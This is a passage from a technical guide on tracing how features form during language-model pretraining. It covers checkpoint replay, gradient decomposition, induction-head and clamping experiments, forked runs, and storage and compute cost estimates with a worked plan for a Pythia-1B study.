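- the order of the batches that follow
- the original training code, settings and library versions
- the same kind and number of processors, with the work divided among them in the same way

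Restarting from a checkpoint without Adam's saved averages makes the first update wrong. Suppose that late in training a weight's average gradient m is 0.01 and √v is 0.1, so Adam moves the weight by a tenth of the learning rate. If the averages restart from zero, Adam's correction for the earliest steps makes m equal to the first new gradient and √v equal to its size, so the weight moves by the full learning rate, ten times as far as it should. A researcher who has the data order but no optimizer files could estimate the averages by computing gradients on the batches just before the checkpoint, but the estimate would be imperfect because the weights were changing during those steps.

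Automatic tools can miss items too. Flor analyzes the program to find which variables a loop changes, but it can miss some, such as the object that sets the learning rate. To compensate, it starts the program from the beginning, loads the saved result of each loop it skips and runs the code between loops as usual. This brings the learning-rate schedule to the right position without repeating the training.

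Even with every file in place, a replay can diverge from the original run because of rounding. If 64 processors replay a run that used 128, they add up the gradients in a different order and get slightly different totals. Whether such a difference grows depends on the curvature of the loss. In the one-weight example from earlier, each step multiplies the difference between two copies by (1 − ηa). When ηa is 0.5, the difference halves at every step. When ηa is 2.1, its size grows by 10% per step, so a difference of 10⁻⁷ reaches 0.01 after about 121 steps. A large network near the edge of stability probably has some directions in which differences shrink and others in which they grow.

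Garcia and colleagues tested Flor on machines with four graphics processors each. Their results show that hindsight logging works at that scale, but they don't show that developers could repeat a run bit for bit on thousands of processors.

### Checking the replay against saved results

At the end of a replay, Flor compares the new log with the original and warns the user if anything differs apart from the added statements. Garcia and colleagues describe the usual metrics, such as loss and accuracy, as a fairly unique fingerprint of a run. This check is quick, but it can miss small differences in the weights if the loss is printed to only four decimal places.

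The next saved checkpoint provides a stricter test. A researcher who replays Pythia from step 1,000 can compare the result at step 2,000 with the public weights. If every number matches, the replay almost certainly followed the original path. Otherwise, the researcher can calculate

‖θ_replay − θ_saved‖ / ‖θ_saved − θ_start‖,

the distance between the two end points divided by how far the original weights moved. If the original weights moved a distance of 10 and the replay ended 0.2 away from them, the ratio is 2%.

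If, from the very first step, the replay's losses clearly differ from those of the original run, the researcher has probably loaded the wrong batch or left out part of the checkpoint. If the losses agree at first and separate gradually, rounding is a more likely cause. The researcher can run a second replay with the same settings to see how much difference rounding alone causes on that hardware.

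A replay can be close to the original run at step 2,000 and still differ from it at the steps in between, because movements in opposite directions can cancel out. An inexact replay is more reliable for measuring slow changes, such as the growth of a probe's accuracy over 500 steps, than for measuring the direction of a single update. A replay that has drifted far from the original is still a valid training run, but a feature may form at a different step in it than in the original.

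### Training twice to find which gradients build a feature

A replay can also give a hook the feature direction it needs before training starts. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained small transformers and fitted probes to the finished models to find the directions of chosen features. They then trained each model again from step 0, with the same starting weights, random seed and data order, and measured at every batch how different parts of the gradient were building those features. Saving all the gradient parts during the first run instead would have taken an enormous amount of disk space.

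The researchers wanted to know why a model trained to predict the next token learns features that don't help with that prediction. In "The keys to the cabinet", the word after "keys" is "to", which could equally well follow "key". Yet the model needs to have represented the plural by the time it reaches "cabinet" and has to predict "are" or "is".

Their method picks one position and one layer, and treats the activation there, r, as a gate. The code calculates the gradient normally, then again with r detached so that no gradient can pass back through it. Comparing the two separates the gradient into three parts:

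- The direct part passes through r and comes from predicting the next token.
- The pre-cached part passes through r and comes from predicting later tokens, whose positions can read r through attention.
- The shared part doesn't pass through r. It still affects r, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position.

Suppose r is the activation at "keys" and we follow the gradient for one weight, with invented values.

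| | From predicting "to" | From predicting "are" |
|---|---|---|
| Normal gradient | 0 | −0.4 |
| Gradient with r detached | 0 | −0.1 |

The direct part is 0 − 0 = 0. The pre-cached part is −0.4 − (−0.1) = −0.3, and the shared part is the −0.1 that remains with r detached. The three parts add up to the full gradient of −0.4. Most of the gradient on this weight therefore comes from using "keys" to prepare for a later prediction.

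To find out whether a part of the gradient builds a given feature, Rofin and colleagues compare the current model θ with the finished model θ*. For a feature with direction w, the mismatch is

R = ½(w · r_θ − w · r_θ*)².

If the finished model's projection on w is 1 and the current one is 0.4, R is 0.18. An update that raises the current projection to 0.41 lowers R by about 0.006. The influence of a part of the gradient is the rate at which following that part would reduce R. It equals the dot product of that part with the gradient of R. Adding up a part's influence over all training steps gives its total contribution to the feature.

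This works directly for plain gradient descent, but Adam complicates it. Adam's average m is a running sum, so the researchers can keep a separate one for each part of the gradient. The average v uses squared gradients, and the square of a sum is not the sum of the squares. They therefore use one v, calculated from the full gradient, to scale all three parts. Suppose the parts are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 on the very first step. The full gradient is 0.5, so √v is also 0.5 after Adam's correction, and the parts account for 60%, 20% and 20% of the update. Running Adam separately on each part would have given three full-sized updates. (The formula printed for Adam includes the minus sign of the update, which would make helpful influences negative. Their results count helpful influences as positive, so anyone implementing the method should check the sign.)

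The parts of this split add up exactly, but the split doesn't predict what would happen if one part were removed. Removing the shared part, for example, would also lower v, which would enlarge the updates from the other two. The mismatch also depends on the feature's final direction, so if a feature rotated during training, the method could miss the gradients that first created it.

The main test used Othello, a board game in which a move can flip the opponent's discs. A six-layer transformer trained on over five million random games learned to predict legal moves, and probes recovered the state of each square. The researchers called an occupied square useful if flipping its disc would change which moves were legal next. The table gives the total influence of each part, with 95% intervals.

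| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Other occupied squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All parts | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, but the other two parts still build a representation. This explains why the model represents the whole board, but represents those squares less accurately. The evidence comes from one training run and, because the calculation is slow, covers only the 16 central squares at every fourth move.

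### Removing part of the gradient

Measuring influence is still observation, so Rofin and colleagues also trained models with parts of the gradient missing. They used "myopic" training, from earlier work by Wu and colleagues, which removes the pre-cached part of the gradient by blocking gradients from the loss at one position to the activations at another. To reduce sharing, they gave the model one set of weights for early positions and another for late ones.

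One artificial task starts with ten random tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three. The next ten tokens repeat whichever token most often followed "A" in the first half. To solve it, the model has to mark the tokens that come after an "A", although this doesn't help it predict the random tokens. Myopic models failed to learn the task, whether or not they used separate weights for the two halves. The pre-cached part of the gradient was therefore necessary for this mechanism.

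The researchers then trained small language models on simple children's stories. After 1,000 steps, the myopic models had an average loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for normal ones. But probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles did about equally well in both. This is good evidence that the models can learn simple syntax without pre-cached gradients, especially since the myopic models were much worse overall. The normal models also learned a feature for a token's position in the story. Pre-cached gradients contributed to that feature, but only from partway through training.

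Training a large model twice is usually too expensive. For Gemma 2, an open model with about two billion weights, Rofin and colleagues instead switched off features in the finished model and compared the effects on the next token with those on later tokens. Features with an unusually high or low ratio between the two effects were more often related to code and formal structure. This method describes how the gradient would act near the final weights, so it can't show which gradients built the features earlier in training.

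### Comparing forked runs

A forked run restarts training from a saved checkpoint with one factor changed. If a feature forms later in the forked run than in the unchanged continuation, the change may have delayed it. The researcher also needs to know how much the timing varies by chance. Suppose the forked run learns plural agreement 300 steps late. If several unchanged continuations with different data orders learn it up to 400 steps apart, one late run is very weak evidence that the change caused the delay.

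Restarting training from successive checkpoints can show when an outcome becomes settled. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Frankle and colleagues (2020) that restarted training from different points, using different random batches each time. Runs restarted from early checkpoints could end in separate low-loss regions, while those restarted from later checkpoints tended to end in the same one.

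Frankle and colleagues distinguished these cases by measuring the loss along a straight line between the final weights of two forks:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B, for t from 0 to 1.

With the loss (θ² − 1)², for example, the weights −1 and +1 both have zero loss, but the point halfway between them has a loss of 1. This barrier shows that the two solutions lie in separate regions. A low barrier doesn't guarantee that two networks use the same mechanism, so researchers still need to compare their features.

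The effect of a change can depend on when in training it is made. Achille and colleagues (2019) found that degrading the training data early caused permanent deficits, while the same degradation later did not. Re-running training from a late checkpoint with one factor changed could therefore wrongly suggest that the factor has no effect on how a feature forms.

### Induction heads and smeared keys

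One of the best-known tests of a cause during training involves induction heads, which continue repeated text. The mechanism usually depends on two attention heads in different layers. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies information mainly from the best matches. In the sequence A B C A B, the first head adds information at C that the previous token was B. At the final B, the second head's query matches the key at C, which contains that information, and the head copies C into the prediction.

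*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked this ability alongside a general score for in-context learning, which is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. If these are 2.4 and 2.8 nats, the score is −0.4, so the additional context lowered the loss by 0.4 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, induction heads formed, the score improved sharply and the overall loss curve showed a small bump.

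To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the network to make induction heads easier to form. Their "smeared key" mixes each token's key with that of the token before it:

k′_j = s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_{j−1}.

With s = 0.3, the key at C is 30% C and 70% B. A query that matches B can then attend to C directly, without an earlier layer copying information about B to C's position, so one layer is enough to form an induction head.

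If induction heads were the main source of in-context learning, smearing the keys should make the sudden improvement appear in one-layer models, which normally lack it, and perhaps earlier in deeper models. If other mechanisms contributed just as much, some of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. With smeared keys, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier.

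This shows that easier access to the previous token can make in-context learning appear earlier. But smeared keys give every attention head information about pairs of neighbouring tokens, which might help mechanisms other than induction heads. A useful control would mix each key with the key from ten tokens earlier, which changes the network by a similar amount without making the usual induction mechanism easier to build. Researchers could also switch off the induction heads in the smeared-key models and measure how much in-context learning remains.

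Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) later made a more exact prediction about timing in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, using a simplified task and a modified transformer. They proved that the weights stay within a 19-dimensional part of weight space during training, and found in experiments that only three of these dimensions account for the formation of an induction head. Within those three, the time until the head forms grows with the square of the context length, so doubling a long context should make formation take about four times as long. Runs that differ only in context length could test whether this holds for ordinary language models, which have more complex data and architectures.

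### Suppressing syntactic attention

The experiment by Chen's group on syntactic structure, mentioned earlier, used masked language models, which predict hidden words from the words on both sides. In these models, some attention heads come to connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. According to Barez and colleagues, this structure emerged during a sharp drop in the loss, before accuracy rose on a grammar test. When Chen's group suppressed the structure, the models' grammar improved later.

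A simple way to suppress such a structure is to add a penalty to the loss:

L′ = L + λS,

where S is the share of attention between grammatically related words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that moving all the attention onto related words would lower L by 0.3. If λ is 0.1, doing so still lowers L′ by 0.2, so training will favour it. If λ is 0.5, it raises L′ by 0.2, and training will push against it. A weak penalty that has no effect on grammar could therefore simply have failed to suppress the structure. Researchers should measure S as well as the final ability.

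The delay that Chen's group found doesn't show that the attention structure is the only route to grammatical ability, because the model still learned that ability later.

Suppressing attention between related words might also block other useful information passing between them. As a control, the researcher could penalise the same amount of attention between unrelated words at similar distances. The researcher could also remove the penalty at different steps in different forks. If grammar improves about 1,000 steps after the structure returns in every fork, this is better evidence that the structure contributes to the improvement than a single delay would be.

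### Clamping activations throughout training

A mechanism may need several parts that the network must learn at the same time. A researcher can separate them by clamping some activations, which means setting them to chosen values at every training step while the rest of the network learns normally.

A small calculation shows why this is useful. Suppose an induction head needs three parts, with strengths a, b and c. They might find the previous token, match it with the current one and copy the answer. The head's output is abc, and its loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to

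bc(1 − abc),

so a learns slowly while b and c are weak. If all three start at 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.01, the output stays below 0.1 for about 800 steps. It then reaches 0.5 in about 120 more. The output seems to appear suddenly, although the parts were strengthening all along.

| Parts clamped at full strength | Steps until the output reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|
| None | About 910 |
| One | About 230 |
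| Two | About 60 |

Clamping two parts removes the initial plateau. Training started slowly because the parts depended on each other to learn, and a researcher could discover this by clamping them in different combinations.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues applied this approach to real networks. By clamping different sets of activations throughout training, they identified three subcircuits that interact to form induction heads and produce the sudden change in the loss. The subcircuits also helped explain how properties of the training data affect when the change occurs.

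Barez and colleagues also conclude from these experiments that many of the heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually and that their effects largely added together, so the sharp change appeared only in the combined result. A researcher who searches for one head that switches on when the loss drops may not find it.

Clamping makes a part work perfectly from the first step, whereas in a normal run the other parts have to learn from its early, unreliable output. With clamping, the other parts may also develop differently because they don't have to correct its mistakes. Singh and colleagues' results show how the parts depend on one another, but the times measured with clamping don't add up to the time a normal network needs. In the invented example, each part takes about 60 steps to learn when the other two are clamped, or about 180 in total, while the unclamped head takes 910.

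### Changing the data or where its gradients go

More recent experiments change the training data to test what a large model learns from it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues trained three models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, filtering the text differently for each model. Models trained without text related to biological hazards did not acquire the targeted knowledge. This shows that the models needed the removed text to acquire that knowledge, but not which features they would have formed from it. Such controlled comparisons are rare at this scale because they are expensive.

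Gradient routing, which Barez and colleagues also describe, gives researchers more control over where features form. During training, text about a chosen concept updates only certain weights, so that the concept's features form there. Researchers can then switch off that part of the network to test what it does. The method shows that training can build a mechanism in a chosen place, but it gives little evidence about where the mechanism would have formed without the restriction.

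Researchers can intervene on a single direction in a model's activations during fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions associated with traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. Adding one of these directions during fine-tuning limited how much the model acquired the trait. This is probably because the added direction already produces the behavior in the training examples, so fine-tuning changes the weights less to produce it. When the researchers stop adding the direction, the model then shows less of the trait than it would after ordinary fine-tuning.

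### Side effects of intervening

Changing part of the training data can also affect what a model learns from the rest. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Borkar and colleagues (2025) in which deleting some people's personal information increased how much the model memorised about others. Adding one person's information amplified memorisation of other people's by about 7.5 times. A feature could likewise strengthen after text is deleted because the remaining examples now have more influence. Removing text also shortens the run unless something replaces it. Neutral text of the same length keeps the number of training steps equal, though the model may learn something from the replacement too.

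Changes to the loss can disturb the optimizer. Suppose a weight's gradients usually have a size of 0.1, and a penalty adds independent gradients with a size of 0.3. Adam divides its steps by √v, which eventually rises from 0.1 to √(0.01 + 0.09), or about 0.32. Its steps in response to the original gradients are then about a third as large as before. If β₂ is 0.999, v takes on the order of 1,000 steps to recover after the penalty ends. If a feature appears late in this fork, the smaller steps might have delayed it, rather than the absence of the structure that the penalty suppressed.

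To measure this effect, the researcher can run another fork with a penalty of similar gradient size on something unrelated to the feature. Probing a few unrelated features would also help. If a penalty on syntactic attention delays agreement by 1,000 steps and the unrelated features by 900, most of the delay has little to do with syntax.

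## Storage, computing and engineering costs, with a worked plan

Each control in an experiment like this is another forked run, which needs a full checkpoint to start from. The number of controls a team can afford depends on the price of training steps and disk space, which the team can estimate before training begins.

### The size of each record

The example model has 6.9 billion weights and 32 layers, and its activations have 4,096 entries. Training follows Pythia's schedule of 143,000 steps, with 2.1 million tokens per step and 154 checkpoints.

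At two bytes per weight, one copy of the weights takes 13.8 GB, and 154 copies take 2.1 TB. A full checkpoint is about seven times as large as one copy because training software commonly keeps a two-byte copy of each weight for fast calculation, a more precise four-byte copy, and four bytes for each of Adam's two averages. That makes 14 bytes per weight, or 97 GB per checkpoint and about 15 TB for all 154. Real checkpoints are close to this size per weight. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 7.7 TB for a full checkpoint of Beam, the AI company Reflection's model with 501 billion weights, which works out to 15.4 bytes per weight.

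Activations are much larger. Each token produces 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, so at two bytes per number a single batch produces 550 GB, the size of 40 copies of the weights. The table compares these records with some smaller ones. A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 TB.

| Record | Size of one reading | How often | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 summary statistics | 4 KB | Every step | 0.6 GB |
| Average activation for two groups of prompts, all layers | 1 MB | Every step | 150 GB |
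| Activations for 50,000 fixed tokens, all layers | 13 GB | 154 checkpoints | 2.0 TB |
| Weights | 13.8 GB | 154 checkpoints | 2.1 TB |
| Full checkpoint | 97 GB | 154 checkpoints | 15 TB |
| Weights, or the batch gradient | 13.8 GB | Every step | 2.0 PB |
| Activations for every training token, all layers | 550 GB | Every step | 79 PB |

Activations for 50,000 tokens take up about as much space as the weights that could reproduce them, so they are worth saving mainly at steps where no weights are saved.

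### The cost of computing

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, two to process the text and four to calculate the gradients. Reflection uses the same approximation for Beam. At this rate, training the 6.9-billion-weight model on 300 billion tokens takes 1.24 × 10²² operations. A processor that sustains 125 trillion operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia A100, would need 27,600 hours.

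The dollar figures below assume $2 per GPU-hour (one hour on one GPU) and $20 to store a terabyte for a month. Actual prices vary a lot, so the ratios matter more than the totals. At these prices, the whole run costs about $55,000. Replaying 1,000 of its 143,000 steps takes 193 GPU-hours, or 0.7% of the computing, and costs $386.

Someone who wants to replay steps 8,000 to 9,000 but has full checkpoints only at steps 5,000 and 10,000 must first repeat 3,000 steps to get there. Storing more checkpoints reduces this waste. Suppose a run has T steps, and developers keep a full checkpoint every s steps. If A is the yearly cost of keeping one checkpoint, C is the cost of one training step, and researchers replay R randomly placed stretches a year, the yearly cost of storage and wasted steps is

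TA/s + RCs/2.

The cost is lowest when s = √(2TA/(RC)). With A at $23 and C at $0.39, the best spacing is about 4,100 steps for one replay a year and 2,100 steps for four.

Features don't form at random times, however, and repeating the early part of training takes little computing without checkpoints. Re-running the first 2,000 steps from the starting weights takes 1.4% of the original computing. Reaching step 100,000 that way would take 70%, so full checkpoints save the most money late in training.

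Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) takes additional computation. For one layer of this model, an SAE with 16,384 features has 2 × 4,096 × 16,384, or 134 million, weights. Fitting it to 400 million tokens, the amount Bayazit and colleagues used for each crosscoder, takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. Running the language model on those tokens to produce the activations takes 17 times as many. One pass can produce the activations for every layer, so the total computation for all 32 layers is less than three times the total for one.

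Covering 32 layers at 154 checkpoints means fitting 4,928 SAEs, which takes about 20% as much computing as pretraining did, or 58% if each SAE has 65,536 features. Starting each SAE from the one fitted at the previous checkpoint, as Xu and colleagues did, could cut the 20% to about 1%, but it risks making features look more continuous across checkpoints than they are. Generating activations as needed is better than storing them, because the activations for 400 million tokens take up 3.3 TB per layer at each checkpoint.

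### Logging on thousands of processors

A few thousand statistics take up almost no disk space, but combining them across processors can take longer than the training step itself. Reflection trained Beam on 6,144 processors. Combining the statistics one at a time took about 15 seconds per measured step, mostly because each needed its own round of communication. Reflection then packed them together so that each group of processors needed only one round. This cut the time to about 1 second, and the team could log every 10 steps instead of every 100.

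Beam's published token counts and running time imply about 473,000 training steps of roughly 3 seconds each. Over the whole run, logging would have added the following:

| Time per reading | Logged every | Time added to the run |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | Step | 82 days |
| 15 seconds | 100 steps | 20 hours |
| 1 second | Step | 5.5 days |
| 1 second | 10 steps | 13 hours |

The run lasted 21.9 days, so logging every step by the slow method would have been impractical. The shorter interval matters for studying features because Beam's batches are so large that 100 steps cover about 5 billion tokens. If induction heads took 2.5 billion tokens to form, as the earlier estimate from other models suggests, readings 100 steps apart would have a 50% chance of including one from that period, while readings 10 steps apart would include about five.

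StepFun, another AI company, solved the same problem differently. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a training run on 4,096 processors that produced nearly 6 million logging messages per step, or about 1,500 from each processor. Combining them during training would have added several seconds to each step, roughly doubling its length. StepFun's processors send their messages to a separate server and keep training while it combines them. This reduced the delay to about 100 milliseconds.

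The detailed log also revealed a problem that barely affected the loss. Both companies' models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the many small networks, called experts, in a layer. Late in StepFun's training, the activations of one or two experts in some deep layers grew rapidly. The median activation size across experts barely changed, so the problem was visible only in the largest values. Developers therefore have their own reasons to build this kind of logging, and a researcher may only need to add a few measurements to it. But both companies' figures are for small summaries and don't cover fitting probes or saving individual activations at that scale.

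### Recording gradients for individual texts

*Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) describes a tool that compresses each text's gradient as it is computed during training. It also collects statistics on how the gradient entries vary together, which improve estimates of each text's influence. This slowed training by 2.6% on Pythia-1B.

An existing tool, LogIX, added 148% in its default setting, nearly all of it from a separate pass over the data to collect those statistics before logging begins. This comparison exaggerates Traceprop's advantage, because LogIX has another setting that skips the separate pass, added 10.7%, and gave better influence estimates than the default. On Pythia-6.9B, the overheads were 11.3% for Traceprop and 27.0% for LogIX's faster setting. Nautival could not explain why the overheads rose with model size, and the two tests used different number formats.

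These were short fine-tuning runs on one A100. The 1-billion-weight test lasted 200 steps, trained only small LoRA adapters, and used eight texts of 128 tokens per step. A Pythia pretraining batch has about 2,000 times as many tokens, and pretraining updates all the weights, so the percentages may not apply there. Storage would probably be manageable. Each text's record has 2,176 numbers with the settings from the 1-billion-weight test. Pythia trained on about 146 million texts, so at four bytes per number the records would take 1.3 TB.

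A record that takes few resources to collect can still be uninformative. In a small transformer trained from scratch, Traceprop's estimates were about as good as LogIX's best, but in a fine-tuned Pythia-160M, Nautival could not distinguish any method's results from noise.

Older tools were designed for much smaller networks. In *Cockpit*, Schneider, Dangel and Hennig (2021) considered anything up to a doubling of training time acceptable, and they tested their monitoring tool on a small image classifier. Each measurement based only on gradients added at most about 25% to the time per step. A larger set that included curvature added 140% when recorded at every step, but recording everything the tool offers every 64 steps didn't slow training much. Doubling the training time may be acceptable for a network that trains in an hour, but for Beam it would have meant another three weeks on 6,144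 processors.

### Engineering work and risk to the run

Computing estimates leave out the time people spend writing and testing the code. *iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) lists manual logging set-up and time-consuming retraining among the burdens of debugging neural networks. If a month of an engineer's time costs $15,000, the same money would buy 7,500 GPU-hours, more than a quarter of the 6.9-billion-weight run.

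Larger training runs justify more engineering work to reduce slowdowns. Beam's pretraining took about 3.2 million GPU-hours, so a 1% slowdown would add 32,000 GPU-hours, or $65,000 at the same price. An engineer could spend four months removing that slowdown and still save money, but the same work on a small model would cost more than it saved.

Reflection saved a full 7.7 TB checkpoint every 250 steps, about every 13 minutes, with negligible effect on training speed. Like Flor, its software writes checkpoints to disk in the background. It also copies the weights and optimizer state out of the processors while they work on the next batch, so training waits only if the copying hasn't finished when the optimizer is about to change the weights. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, the same system can also export activations. Keeping every checkpoint from the run would take almost 15 PB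 of storage.

Adding measurements can also crash the run if it has little memory to spare, since eight texts of 2,048 tokens produce 4.3 GB of activations in the 6.9-billion-weight model and a faulty hook may keep them in memory. Beam's training recovered from 103 interruptions. It typically resumed within 10 minutes but took about an hour to return to nearly full speed. If a faulty hook had caused one extra crash a day, the lost time could have exceeded the 13 hours that logging every tenth step would take.

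A team can reduce this risk by making the logging code skip a reading when something fails, and by having a separate program do slow work such as writing files. It should also test the exact code at a smaller scale. Before launching, Reflection ran the final version on fewer processors and compared its loss, speed and peak memory with the expected values.

The hooks also have to be ready before launch. Reflection froze the code at launch and afterwards added only selected fixes. It restarted with a larger set of improvements for the last 20% of training, but most features that form early would already exist by then. A researcher who misses the launch has to rely on a replay.

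### A plan for a one-billion-weight model

Suppose a team is about to pretrain a model like Pythia-1B, with 16 layers of width 2,048, and wants to know how the model comes to represent whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. By the estimate above, training takes about 4,000 GPU-hours and costs $8,000. On 64 GPUs it takes 2.6 days, at 1.6 seconds per step.

**Before training**, the team writes 2,000 short prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet". Half have plural subjects, and half of each kind have a noun of the opposite number just before the verb, giving four groups of 500. The team makes sure none of the prompts appear in the training data and reserves some nouns for testing the probes.

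The team then trains three 70-million-weight models for 5,000 steps each, to test the code and see roughly when agreement develops. Pythia-6.9B's answers had improved by step 1,000, so the plan is to save checkpoints frequently during the first 3,000 steps. If the small models learn agreement later, the team should extend this period. Finally, the team runs the 100-step comparison described earlier to check that the hooks don't alter training.

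**During training**, the team keeps these records:

| Record | Steps | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16; every 25 from 0 to 3,000; then every 1,000 | 532 GB |
| Full checkpoints | Every 250 from 0 to 3,000; then every 5,000; and the last step | 588 GB |
| Training text as tokens, with the order of the batches | All | 601 GB |
| Activations at the last token of every prompt, at the first layer's input and every layer's output | Every 10 up to 3,000 | 42 GB |
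| Average activation for each group of prompts, and each prompt's score for the right verb minus the wrong one | Every step up to 3,000; then every 100 | 2.5 GB |

After the run, the team can use the saved prompt activations to fit a new probe at every 10th step, and the averages cover the steps in between. The team doesn't save activations for the training text or the gradient at every step, because it can recompute both for any short stretch of the run.

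**After training**, the team works in this order:

1. It fits probes at every layer and dates the signal to the first of three consecutive readings clearly above the step-0 score. It compares this date with the point at which the model starts to prefer the right verb.
2. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises between steps 400 and 700. The team replays steps 250 to 750 and checks the result against the saved weights every 25 steps. This time it records every update to the "are" and "is" rows of the readout, and a compressed gradient for each text. A second replay without the gradient records shows how far rounding alone can move the weights.
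3. It fits SAEs to one middle layer at 12 checkpoints, including step 0, using two random seeds to provide a baseline.
4. It trains four more models from other seeds to step 3,000, to see how much the date varies.
5. It starts 12 forked runs at step 250 and continues them to step 2,000. Four change only the order of the data. Four replace the texts whose gradients did most to build the plural direction with neutral text, and four replace the same number of randomly chosen texts.

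The forked runs are the most likely to give an unclear result. Almost all English text contains subject–verb agreement, so the model may learn it just as quickly from the texts that remain. A null result would show that the model didn't need the removed texts, but the method could still have chosen the right ones.

| Work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Three small models | 30 |
| Test of the hooks | 8 |
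| Live measurements, at half a second each | 40 |
| Two replays, allowing double time for the one that records gradients | 42 |
| SAEs | 30 |
| Four more seeds | 350 |
| Twelve forked runs | 610 |
| Total | 1,110 |

This adds 28% to the computing for the original run, or about $2,200. Describing how the feature formed in one run takes 150 GPU-hours, less than 4% of the original run's computing. Most of the rest is used to find out whether the timing is typical and what caused it. Storage, including the prompt activations from the extra runs, comes to 2.2 TB and costs about $530 a year. If one person works on the project for three months, their time costs $45,000, about four-fifths of the total even with the original training run included.

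A team with less money should drop the forked runs first and report its findings without claiming causes. It should keep the data order and the full checkpoints, which cost only $141 a year to store and can't be added after the run without repeating the training.

### Working only from public checkpoints

Someone outside the team should first find out which questions they can answer from existing files. Verma calls this rule "Re-Mine Before Re-Run". It comes from a project that catalogued about 14 TB of old checkpoints, then the logs, and ran small analysis scripts on both.

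One of these analyses led Verma to cancel a longer training run. Verma tested a model on 30 mathematics problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained model did slightly better with one attempt per problem, but with 64 attempts it solved 19 and the original solved 20. Training seemed to have made the model more reliable without extending what it could do. Thirty problems are too few to show that the original model was better, but the result was enough to doubt that the longer run was worth the expense.

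The catalogue should record what each file contains, because labels can be wrong. One of Verma's folders was named after a number format that the run had not used, and for a while the analysis treated a 14-billion-weight model as a 4-billion-weight one. Counting the weights in a file catches a mistaken model size. Measuring a checkpoint's loss on a standard text and comparing it with a published value can catch other errors.

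For the subject-number question, all 154 Pythia-1B checkpoints take up 308 GB and download in under an hour at 100 MB per second. Running the 2,000 prompts through all of them takes less than a minute of computing, so most of the time goes on loading files. The whole analysis should fit into a day on one processor. PolyPythias can replace the four extra seeds. Its ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 total only 24 GB, though the results would be for a smaller model.

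The public files include no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, when agreement seems to develop. If EleutherAI's repository has a usable full checkpoint for step 512, replaying those 488 steps takes about 14 GPU-hours and costs less than $30, though getting the old code to run takes additional work. For a model without public optimizer files, training a small model from the beginning and saving it often is usually simpler.

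Reusing an archive also makes chance findings more likely. Someone who tests 20 unrelated features, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of getting at least one. With PolyPythias, a researcher can avoid much of this risk by exploring five of the seeds and testing any findings on the other five.
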